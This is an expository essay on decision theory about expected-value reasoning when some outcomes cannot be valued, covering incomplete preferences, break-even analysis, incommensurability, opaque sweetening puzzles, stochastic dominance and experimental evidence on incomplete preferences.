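# Expected-value reasoning when outcomes cannot be evaluated on current moral standards

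## Expected value and the outcome without a value

Expected value is a score for an option whose outcome is uncertain. The chooser lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds the products. The chooser should then take the option with the highest total. Economists, regulators and many moral philosophers reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats this as the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, with value understood as desirability according to the person choosing.

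Suppose someone can start a project or leave it alone, and leaving it alone has the value 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project succeeds | 0.7 | +10 | +7 |
| The project fails | 0.2 | −20 | −4 |
| The project turns into something else | 0.1 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +3.5 |

The total of 3.5 is above 0, so the project is worth starting. Only one of the three outcomes will happen, so nobody will receive 3.5. The total is only useful for comparing options.

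Calculating expected value requires a value for every possible outcome, but some outcomes cannot be given even a rough value on current moral standards. These outcomes are called unevaluable. The chooser may still be able to describe such an outcome, at least in part, and say how likely it is. Philosophers have discussed unevaluable outcomes in connection with choices between careers, decisions that would remake a person's character, and technologies that might replace the human species.

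### How an outcome gets its number

Calculating expected value requires more than a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. If one gamble has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers show only order, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10, and then the second gamble averages 5 and looks better. The ordinalists held that utility (value to the chooser) is not a numerical quantity. Their view therefore threatened the whole method, because, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, averaging requires a quantity.

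Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived the quantity from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the procedure with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She compares Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Similarly, the +5 in the table means that the chooser is indifferent between the third outcome and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of success and a 1/6 chance of failure, since the gamble's expected value is 5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 20 = 5.

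A blank in the value column then means that there is no chance of success at which the chooser would call the gamble and the third outcome equal. She may prefer the third outcome when the chance is very low and the gamble when it is very high, with a wide range in between where she has no preference but is not indifferent either. Or she may have no preference at any chance of success, which is a much worse position.

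Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

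The theorem is that a chooser's preferences among lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility scale on which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. Her preferences determine that scale except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

This result is weaker than people sometimes think. The proof assumes someone who can already compare everything, and the numbers represent her comparisons. It doesn't provide a way to make comparisons she lacks. It also doesn't show that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, or that an outcome she rates highly is good.

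### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient, a remark quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021). The economist Robert Aumann built a theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Doubts about completeness are easy to share when one tries to decide, for example, whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.

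Defining a preference as whatever a person chooses makes everyone's preferences complete, because everyone ends up choosing something. I doubt this definition helps anyone who wants a reason to choose, since it treats even a random pick as a judgement that the thing picked was at least as good. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better, and many of them hold that rationality restricts these judgements without requiring one for every pair of options. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, do require that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions. A way of filling all the gaps is called a completion.

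Once completeness goes, a set of scales replaces the single scale. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, and proved that for a broad class of outcomes (any finite list qualifies) there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

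where E_p(u) is the expected value of lottery p by the function u. The chooser ranks one option above another only when the functions do not conflict. Suppose that two functions in her set agree about success, failure and doing nothing, but one puts the third outcome of the project at −10 and the other puts it at −50. The project's expected value is +2 by one and −2 by the other, so she neither prefers the project, nor prefers leaving it alone, nor is indifferent.

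Aumann looked for a single function that respects all the preferences the chooser does have. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a function exists in their setting too, but pointed out that nobody can recover the original preferences from it, because it doesn't show where the gaps were. An analyst who picks the first completion and reports that the project is worth +2 has made no arithmetical mistake, but the reader has no way of learning that an equally faithful completion gave −2.

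### The break-even test

If the third value is left blank and called x, the expected value of starting the project is 7 − 4 + 0.1x, or 3 + 0.1x. The break-even value of x is −30, where this equals the 0 for doing nothing. Starting the project is better than doing nothing if x is above −30 and worse if it is below. The chooser can decide without knowing whether x is +8 or −12, or whether any exact figure would be meaningful.

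She can compare x with −30 by considering a choice between certain failure (worth −20) and a gamble with a 75% chance of x and a 25% chance of success (worth 10). If x were worth −30, she would be indifferent, because the gamble's expected value would also be −20 (0.75 × −30 + 0.25 × 10). If she would clearly prefer the gamble, she has placed x above −30 and can start the project, though x still has no numerical value.

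United States agencies apply the same test to regulations. Circular A-4, the government's guidance on regulatory analysis, directs them to work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before a rule yields zero net benefits. The guidance dates from 2003. The Office of Management and Budget replaced it in 2023 and, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, reinstated it in February 2025. *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) gives the fullest defence of the practice. Its author, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012. He discusses a Justice Department rule on making toilets accessible to wheelchair users. For one type of room, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by about $32.6 million a year. Dividing by 677 million uses a year, the department found that the rule would break even if users valued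 safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. It only had to judge whether these benefits were worth more than that, without estimating their exact value. For another type, with fewer rooms and higher building costs, the break-even figure was about $2.20 a visit.

When a value is unknown, a lower bound on it can be enough to justify acting, and an upper bound can be enough to justify holding back. As an example of an upper bound, Sunstein imagines a $200 million rule that would modestly improve twenty small, unremarkable bodies of water, where it is hard to see how the improvement to each could be worth $10 million. If an agency has no bound of its own, he suggests borrowing one from a comparable case that already has a value, such as the roughly $9 million that agencies then used for a statistical life. If there is no comparable case either, break-even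 analysis can show only that the rule is justified if its benefits reach a certain level. This does not settle the decision, but he thinks it is useful because it identifies what information is missing.

Daniel Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied that bounds may be no easier to judge than values. Agencies use the test when they are too uncertain to give an estimate, and it may be optimistic to assume that they can still reliably say how high or low the figure could go. His examples are disasters that officials left out of the plausible range, including passenger jets used as weapons and tsunamis that cause reactor meltdowns. He also warned against asking only whether the harm will *probably* pass the break-even point. If x has a nine in ten chance of being −5 and a one in ten chance of being −500, it is very likely to be well above the break-even point of −30, but its average is −54.5,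 so the project is a bad one.

I think Farber's objection has more force here than in the regulatory cases he discussed. The officials in those cases mostly knew how bad a meltdown would be but misjudged whether it could happen. When an outcome can't be evaluated, setting a bound on its value is itself a value judgement. It requires only one comparison, where the full method requires many, but the chooser may be unable to make even that one. Then 3 + 0.1x could be anything, so the +3 from the known rows is no argument for going ahead. Likewise, if the known rows had come to −3, a supporter of going ahead would have no grounds for assuming that x was above +30, as it would need to be for the total to be positive.

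Leaving the row out still assigns the unknown outcome a value. If we drop it and keep the total of 3, we set x at 0. If we instead rescale the other probabilities so that they add to 1, we get 3.33, which amounts to assuming that the unknown outcome is worth the average of the known ones. Either valuation might be right, but whoever uses it ought to defend it.

The threshold also depends heavily on the probability of the third outcome. If another tenth moves from success to the third outcome, the total becomes 2 + 0.2x and the break-even value is −10. If the third outcome's probability is instead cut to one in a hundred, and the difference goes to success, the break-even value falls to −390. So a chooser with a firm lower bound on x can still choose wrongly by guessing the odds carelessly.

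### Four ways to lack a value

Ordinary uncertainty is about which outcome will happen. A mountaineer who does not know whether a storm is coming can still say how bad it would be to meet one near the summit. Even if she has no good statistics, her problem is with the probability, and better forecasts would help her. The problem here is a missing value. One can tell the two problems apart by supposing the outcome certain. If the chooser knew that the third outcome would follow, she would no longer be uncertain about what would happen, but she might still have no value for it. A chooser can lack a value for an outcome in four ways.

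She may be unable to rank the outcome against others. Philosophers call this incommensurability, a word used, according to Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here, two outcomes are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. In Joseph Raz's standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

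Philosophers disagree about what this small-improvement test shows. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, one thing can be "on a par" with another, as she thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are in creativity. On her view the careers are comparable, and a person can be justified in choosing either. John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, attributes the result to vagueness in the word "better", which has borderline cases just as "bald" does. It may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better, with no fourth relation involved. His argument depends on a contested principle about comparatives, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* raises doubts about it. Neither side can supply the single number that the table needs, but a bound is often easy to find. Both careers, for example, are plainly better than destitution. How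 to choose between prospects with unranked outcomes is a separate question.

The chooser may instead be unable to know beforehand what the outcome is like. Someone deaf from birth can learn a great deal about acoustics and the ear without learning what it is like to hear music, and may have no basis for saying how much hearing it would matter to her. This resembles ignorance of a fact, except that no inquiry open to her before the choice would supply the missing knowledge. She may still get a rough bound on how much it would matter from people who have made the same choice, if there are any and they resemble her.

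The outcome may also change the values with which the chooser judges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a mild form of this, in which a person who has chosen the law comes to appreciate it more and is by then right to prefer it. In stronger forms the change is abrupt, and Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis may then be no help, since the self who would enjoy or suffer the result is not the self making the calculation. A transformative experience combines this difficulty with the previous one, because it both teaches the person what she could not have known without it and changes her values. The chooser may then be able to assign the outcome several values but have no way to settle on one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets incomplete preferences in roughly this way, as those of someone unsure of their own future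 tastes, with one utility function for each possible taste.

Lastly, nobody may have a concept or a moral rule that covers the outcome. Sometimes nobody has thought of the outcome, and it is listed only as part of a catch-all entry, "anything else". In other cases people can describe the outcome, but their rules were made for a world in which it could not occur. This faintly resembles what philosophers call noncomparability. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, because tastiness does not apply to either. Philosophers usually set such cases aside as irrelevant to choice, but a new kind of outcome can put people in a similar position about something they do have to decide. A bound is hardest to defend in this case, because setting one means claiming that the outcome is at least no worse than some familiar thing, and by hypothesis the familiar standards do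 not apply to it.

### By whose standard

So far, x has meant how much the chooser values the outcome when choosing. This follows decision theory's definition of desirability, but it is one of three standards someone might use. The other two are the values people will hold after the choice and the values that are correct regardless of who holds them, if there are any.

The recommendation can depend on which moral standard is used. Suppose the third outcome would change people's values, and that it scores −40 by their current values and +15 by their new ones, with the other rows unchanged. The project's expected value is then −1 by the current standard and +4.5 by the later one. People who apply different standards can therefore disagree about whether to start the project even if they agree about every fact and probability.

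The present standard has some appeal, since the chooser has to decide with whatever values they have. But a society that always used it could not recognize a future improvement in its own morals unless it already partly agreed with it. Judging by later values respects the people who will live with the result, but any change that made people content with the change would then count as good, even if it came from a drug that did nothing except produce contentment. The correct standard would avoid both faults, and people seem to have it in mind when they worry that their present values are mistaken. However, it is hard to know what the correct standard requires. A person unsure which moral theory is right (moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about what will happen) cannot simply use it to find the value of x. The correct standard may also have gaps of its own, because Raz and Chang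 make claims about how good things are, not only about what people prefer.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not justify averaging the −40 with the +15, because it does not provide a common unit for different people's scales. Two travellers can rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam identically, and be indifferent at the same odds, even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least. The same seems to hold for one person before and after her values change, so the average is meaningless without a rate for converting points on the later scale into points on the present one.

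## Two boxes and a dollar: outcomes that cannot be ranked

Someone who cannot rank two outcomes may still have to choose between gambles on them. The standard example comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In the version in Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the two prizes are a skiing holiday in the Alps and a beach holiday. The chooser prefers neither, but she isn't indifferent, because adding a dollar to either holiday doesn't make her prefer it to the other. She does prefer each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one. Hare describes her attitude as insensitive to mild sweetening, and philosophers call the puzzle opaque sweetening.

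A fair coin decides which voucher goes into which of two opaque boxes. The chooser doesn't see how the coin lands, but she sees a dollar go into the right-hand box. She may then take one of the boxes.

| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Left-hand box | B | A |

Nobody doubts that she may take the right-hand box. The dispute is about whether she may take the left-hand one.

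If we read the table column by column, the dollar makes no difference. On heads, she is choosing between the beach and skiing plus a dollar, and on tails, between skiing and the beach plus a dollar. She has no preference in either case. If we read the table row by row, the right-hand box looks plainly better, because both boxes give an even chance of each holiday and the right-hand box adds a dollar.

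### Why every completion favours the right-hand box

Suppose we fill the gaps in her preferences in some way, and let u be the utility function for that completion. The right-hand box's advantage in expected value is

½u(A + $1) + ½u(B + $1) − ½u(B) − ½u(A)

= ½[u(A + $1) − u(A)] + ½[u(B + $1) − u(B)].

A completion keeps all her existing preferences and adds new ones. She prefers A + $1 to A and B + $1 to B, so both brackets are positive on every completion, and so is their sum. If skiing is worth 100, the beach 40 and a dollar 1, the box with the dollar has an expected value of 71 and the other box 70. If the beach is worth 900 and skiing 40, the expected values are 471 and 470. The proof doesn't require comparing skiing with the beach, because each holiday appears once on each side with the same weight.

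Hare turned this into a rule he called prospectism, under which an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected value on at least one completion. The left-hand box has the highest expected value on none, so she may not take it. The rule is lenient when there is no uncertainty. If she can choose freely among A, A + $1 and B, it rules out only A. I. J. Good and Paul Weirich had defended very similar rules before Hare, and the sets of utility functions that economists use for incomplete preferences also rank the right-hand box higher.

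Hare called the problem "a fork in the road" for decision theory. He leaned towards prospectism, but he also developed the alternative, deferentialism, on which she may take either box.

### The case for judging by prospects

A prospect is a list of the outcomes an option might bring, each with its probability. Hare used a simpler game to argue for judging options by their prospects. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe both this game and the original in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. In the simpler game, a coin toss determines whether A or B goes into a single box, and the chooser may take the box alone or the box and a dollar. She must obviously take the dollar. Taking the box and the dollar has the same prospect as taking the right-hand box in the original game, and taking the box alone has the same prospect as taking the left-hand box. If prospects determine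 what she may do, she must therefore take the right-hand box in the original game.

Hare also argued from the chooser's reasons. The dollar is a reason for her to take the right-hand box. She knows of nothing that favours the left-hand box over the right, and it is irrational to do something one has no reason to do when one has a reason to do something else.

Another of his arguments, restated in Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), uses a mirror image of the right-hand box, which gives B + $1 on heads and A + $1 on tails. This option is better than the left-hand box whichever way the coin lands, because it gives her the same holiday plus a dollar. It differs from the right-hand box only in which side of a fair coin brings which holiday. If that makes no difference to her, she should also prefer the right-hand box to the left-hand one.

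### The case for allowing either box

The opposing view starts from what she would think if she could look inside. She would see either skiing and a dollar in one box and the beach in the other, or the beach and a dollar in one and skiing in the other. In both cases she would have no preference, and Hare argued that she may defer to this better-informed version of herself. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, applies the idea to rescues. Someone might have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. According to deferentialism, the rescuer may still have no preference without knowing who is in which place. But if each person is equally likely to be in either place, judging by prospects requires the rescuer to prefer the nearer one, because going there gives both people the same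 chance of rescue as going to the farther place, half an hour sooner.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argued that the theories philosophers had endorsed for cases like this all violate a constraint that any satisfactory theory must meet. She tied how a person should judge an option's expected value to what the person knows about its actual value. If the chooser knows that the right-hand box is not actually better, a theory should not require her to take it. A theory that does so imposes requirements, in words that Doody quotes, "that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value".

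Bales and colleagues defended a similar principle called Competitiveness. An option is competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative, and choosing a competitive option is always permissible. They presented it as related to dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. Dominance doesn't settle the choice between the two boxes, because neither box's outcome is at least as good as the other's in either column. Neither outcome is worse, though, so Competitiveness permits choosing either box.

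They also answered Hare's arguments. In the single-box game, they said, she obviously must take the dollar, because it leaves her better off however the coin lands. This is ordinary dominance, so the game is no evidence that prospects are what matter. To the argument from reasons, they replied that she does prefer having a dollar if everything else is equal, but here taking it also means giving up the holiday in the other box.

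To show what can go wrong when someone counts reasons item by item, they imagined a person who has lost everything in a fire. A charity offers the person two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decided which voucher went in which box. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, each box contains a suit.

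| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
| Left-hand box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

The person can't rank the vouchers but very strongly prefers a casual voucher together with a suit to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher, so the left-hand box seems the right choice. But if the items are counted separately, both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and the only difference is the dollar in the right-hand box. The example is a good objection to Hare's argument from reasons. It is a weaker objection to his argument from prospects, because a prospect is a list of whole outcomes, and the two boxes offer different combinations of goods.

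### Stochastic dominance

Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), defended the right-hand box with a principle that economists already used for money. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome that either could bring, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate it with a coin flip:

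| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $4 | $2 |
| Second gamble | $1 | $3 |

The $4-or-$2 gamble pays less than the other on tails. But it is certain to pay at least $2 and has a half chance of paying $4, while the other has only a half chance of paying at least $2 and no chance of paying $4. Both are certain to pay at least $1 and have a half chance of paying at least $3. Anyone who wants money should therefore take the $4-or-$2 gamble. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) calls this principle, stochastic dominance, extremely modest, since it only formalizes the idea that a given chance of a better payoff is better than the same chance of a worse one.

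Bader argued that the principle still holds when some outcomes can't be ranked. In Hare's game, each box gives a half chance of something at least as good as skiing and a half chance of something at least as good as the beach. Only the right-hand box gives any chance of something at least as good as skiing plus a dollar, or as the beach plus a dollar, so it stochastically dominates the left-hand box.

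Francis and Gustafsson challenged the statewise view by doubting that people may always defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives A + $1 on heads and A on tails, while another gives A on heads and A + $1 on tails. The chooser knows that she won't be indifferent once she learns how the coin landed, because one gamble will have paid a dollar more. But she should be indifferent now. So she shouldn't always adopt in advance an attitude she knows full information would give her. A defender of deference must explain why she may adopt "no preference" in advance if she may not adopt "not indifferent" in the same way.

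They also asked what would follow if a chooser treated states in which she can't rank the outcomes as neutral and let the remaining states decide. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A + $1 | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A + $1 | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A + $1 |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in state 1, and she can't rank their outcomes in the other two states. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. She would therefore prefer each gamble to the next in a circle, although all three offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Bales and colleagues face a version of this problem because they suggested that when some options are competitive and others are not, the chooser must take a competitive one. If she followed that stronger principle and someone offered her the gambles in pairs,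 she would go round the same circle. Competitiveness itself avoids the problem because it only permits choices and doesn't require them.

### The argument from the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson then argued for the right-hand box from three premises, none of which is about gambles between unrankable outcomes. The first is transitivity. The second is the sure-thing principle: if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, the chooser can ignore those states when comparing them. The third is that she doesn't mind which side of a fair coin brings which of two things, provided one is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about.

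Suppose that she can't rank an apple and an orange, and that both are better than poison in every respect. There are three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Going from gamble 1 to gamble 2 swaps the apple with the poison and leaves state 2 alone, so she is indifferent between them. She is likewise indifferent when going from 2 to 3 swaps the poison with the orange, and when going from 3 to 4 swaps the poison with the apple. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so she can ignore that state. Gamble 1 gives an apple in one of the remaining states and an orange in the other, and gamble 4 reverses them. She therefore doesn't mind which side of the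 coin brings which fruit, even though she can't rank the fruit.

The left-hand box is as good as its mirror image, which gives A on heads and B on tails. The right-hand box is better than that mirror image, because it gives the same outcome plus a dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails. By transitivity, the right-hand box is also better than the left-hand box.

One could object that the premise about apples and poison already contains most of the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the doubts about stochastic reasoning all arose from outcomes that can't be ranked, and nobody had such doubts about apples and poison. Giving up the premise would mean giving up nearly all stochastic reasoning. Their reply seems right, and it leaves anyone who allows the left-hand box with a hard choice, because they must give up at least one of that premise, transitivity and the sure-thing principle.

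### Doody's impossibility results

Doody stated exactly which principles conflict in Hare's puzzle. No theory that allows incomplete preferences of this kind can keep all four of the following:

- Neutrality: if every outcome is equally likely under two options, the chooser must be indifferent between them.
- Strict dominance: if she prefers one option's outcome in every state, she must prefer that option.
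- Sensitivity to sweetening: if she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she must prefer X to Z.
- Never worse: if there is no state in which she prefers an option's outcome, she is not required to prefer that option.

The left-hand box is equal to its mirror image by neutrality, and the right-hand box is better than that mirror image by strict dominance. Sensitivity to sweetening then implies that the right-hand box is better than the left-hand box, but the never-worse principle implies that she does not have to prefer it.

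Doody didn't think this conflict was very deep, because hardly anyone would find both principles attractive. People accept neutrality because they think it doesn't matter which state brings which outcome, while others accept the never-worse principle because they think it does. He therefore looked for a conflict among principles that each side could accept.

He replaced neutrality with a principle that compares outcomes only within a state. Suppose the chooser can rank the two options' outcomes in every state. She should be indifferent if the amount by which one option might turn out better, weighted by probability, is the same for both. This is enough to favour the right-hand box. Doody's argument uses two buttons. Pressing button A brings the chooser skiing on heads and nothing on tails, and not pressing it brings skiing on tails and nothing on heads. Pressing button B brings the beach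 on tails, and not pressing it brings the beach on heads. She should be indifferent about each button, whatever she does with the other, because she is equally likely to gain or lose the same holiday by pressing it. So she should be indifferent between pressing both, which brings skiing on heads and the beach on tails, and pressing neither, which brings the reverse. Adding a bonus for pressing both makes that the better option and gives the choice the same structure as Hare's. The argument assumes that having one holiday doesn't change what the other is worth to her.

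He also weakened the never-worse principle. In its new form, she is not required to reject an option that is never worse than the alternative and is more than 50% likely to be better. The new principles still conflict. In Doody's game the bonus is $20, and the chooser can pay $2.50 to be sure of the box with the bonus. Alternatively she can leave it to a die, which gives her the other box on a one and the bonus box, free of charge, on anything else. Doody links the two with a chain of options:

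| | Die shows 1: heads | Die shows 1: tails | Die shows 2–6: heads | Die shows 2–6: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the bonus box | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Other box plus $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 |
| Other box plus a lottery | B | A | B + $20.25 | A + $20.25 |
| Leave it to the die | B | A | A + $20 | B + $20 |

She must prefer each row to the one below it. Paying beats the other box plus $17 by the button argument, with 50 cents as the bonus. A sure $17 beats the lottery, which is worth only $16.875 on average to someone neutral about risk. The lottery row beats the die by another button argument, with a bonus of 25 cents whenever the die shows two or more. By transitivity, she must prefer paying to leaving it to the die. But leaving it to the die is never worse than paying, because she can't rank the outcomes if the die shows a one,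 and she is $2.50 better off if it shows anything else. So under the weakened principle, she need not prefer to pay.

Doody saw two promising responses. Those who judge by prospects can reject even the weakened principle, but they must then explain why it seems right. Those who judge state by state can reject transitivity, but they risk making a cycle of choices that loses them money.

The figures suggest an explanation for the prospects side. When the die shows a one, she gets the other holiday and also loses $17.50. "Never worse" is still true because she can't rank the two outcomes, though she could rank the loss of money by itself. The fair coin makes the exchange of holidays even out, but the money doesn't. A one-in-six chance of losing $17.50 costs her $2.92 on average, while a five-in-six chance of saving $2.50 gains her only $2.08.

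### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman found a separate puzzle that doesn't depend on which state brings which prize. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. Each additional marble is worth as much to her as the last, the same goes for matchsticks, and she is neutral about risk. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone offers to toss a fair coin to decide which trade she makes.

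On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, and she would gladly accept that as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has. Under Lederman's principle of negative dominance, one gamble can be preferable to another only if some prize in the first is preferable to some prize in the second, so she should not prefer the coin toss to what she has.

Negative dominance conflicts with two other principles taken together. One is that when only marbles or only matchsticks vary, a gamble is worth its average to her, which is little more than what it means to be neutral about risk and value each one equally. The other is the independence condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A gamble on winning or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to her on average, and so is the same gamble with marbles. By independence, a four-sided die that gives each of those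 four results an equal chance is worth nothing either. Now add four marbles to the result that loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses four marbles. The die has become better than nothing. Its improved results are:

| Die result | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | +4 |
| 3 | 0 | +4 |
| 4 | +4 | −4 |

In results 2 and 3, she gets four marbles and loses two matchsticks on average. In results 1 and 4, she gets four matchsticks and loses two marbles on average. So the improved die is worth exactly as much to her as the coin toss, and she should prefer the coin toss to what she has.

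Bader's argument doesn't settle this case, because neither gamble stochastically dominates the other. Completions that match how she values the two things do settle it. If a matchstick is worth a and a marble b, the coin toss is worth ½(4a − 2b) + ½(4b − 2a) = a + b, which is positive on every such completion. Lederman acknowledged that theories built on sets of utility functions have this result, but he was not fully satisfied with them and developed an alternative that gives up independence.

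Francis and Gustafsson thought negative dominance was the principle to abandon. They imagined a choice between a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday linearly should therefore prefer the first job, which is better on average in both respects, even if she can't rank it against either of the gamble's outcomes.

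Lederman also used Mira to argue against the statewise view. One gamble loses her four matchsticks on heads and wins her four on tails. Another loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four on tails. Each gamble involves only one kind of object, so she should value the matchstick gamble at nothing and the marble gamble at one marble. But she can't rank the two gambles' results on either heads or tails, so on the statewise view she may choose the matchstick gamble over the marble gamble. Hare's deferentialism has a worse problem. It would permit her to turn down a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails, although only matchsticks are at stake and she can rank all the outcomes. This is because it applies a different completion in each state, so it can give matchsticks a low value on heads and a high one on tails.

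### Whether people have such preferences

None of this matters much if nobody has incomplete preferences, or if having them is always a mistake. Bales and colleagues argued that it is not a mistake, partly because a finite mind can't hold a consistent ranking of infinitely many outcomes. They conceded that incomplete preferences can cost people money. Someone who owns A may swap it for B, pay ten cents to improve B, swap the improved B back for A, and start again. Her preferences allow every exchange, but she loses ten cents each time she repeats the cycle. Complete preferences can create similar traps, and she may be able to avoid this one by making a plan or remembering her earlier choices, but they left the problem open.

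Whether people actually have incomplete preferences is hard to test, because in most experiments they have to choose something. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) addressed this by letting subjects give ranges and randomize between bets. The 218 subjects, all University of Toronto undergraduates, completed twelve rounds online. In most rounds they saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger. For each shape, they stated the chance of winning the prize that they considered equivalent to betting on it, as a single number or a range. They also chose between the two bets, or set the odds at which a random draw would choose for them.

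A range doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete, because someone with complete preferences might like to hedge. The researchers therefore worked out which combinations of answers a person with complete preferences could give, assuming that the preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity and never rank a mixture of two options below both of them. An even mixture of the two bets wins half the time whichever shape is larger, which limits how far the ranges for both bets can extend above one half. A subject who gives a range of 45–55% for both bets and then mixes them evenly exceeds this limit.

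In 59% of rounds subjects gave two single numbers, and most of those answers fitted ordinary expected utility. In the other 41% they gave at least one range, and in 43% of those rounds, or about one round in six overall, no preferences of the kind tested could explain their answers. Such unexplained answers came from 73% of subjects at least once and from 42% in three or more rounds. Confusion and haste are unlikely explanations, because subjects who had done well on a comprehension quiz gave these answers nearly as often, and the answers tended to come in rounds where people took longer.

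One round showed two squares, and another showed two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Subjects bet correctly about equally often, 58% of the time with squares and 55% with rectangles. With squares, half of the subjects put both bets at exactly 50%, which indicates indifference. With rectangles, only 18% did, and 54% gave a range. Comparing rectangles means weighing two lengths against each other, so the added dimension seems to have replaced indifference with an inability to rank.

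This is good evidence that completeness fails as a description of how people choose, but the subjects' difficulty differs from the one in Hare's puzzle. Every subject wanted the money, and they could have found the correct answer for each pair of shapes with a ruler. They were unsure about a fact, whereas Hare's chooser could not find out by measurement whether skiing is better than the beach. An experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, which Halevy and colleagues discuss, is closer to Hare's case because it used lotteries with known odds. Many of its subjects gave wide ranges for what a lottery was worth to them, but the design could not distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for hedging.

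### Matched and unmatched chances

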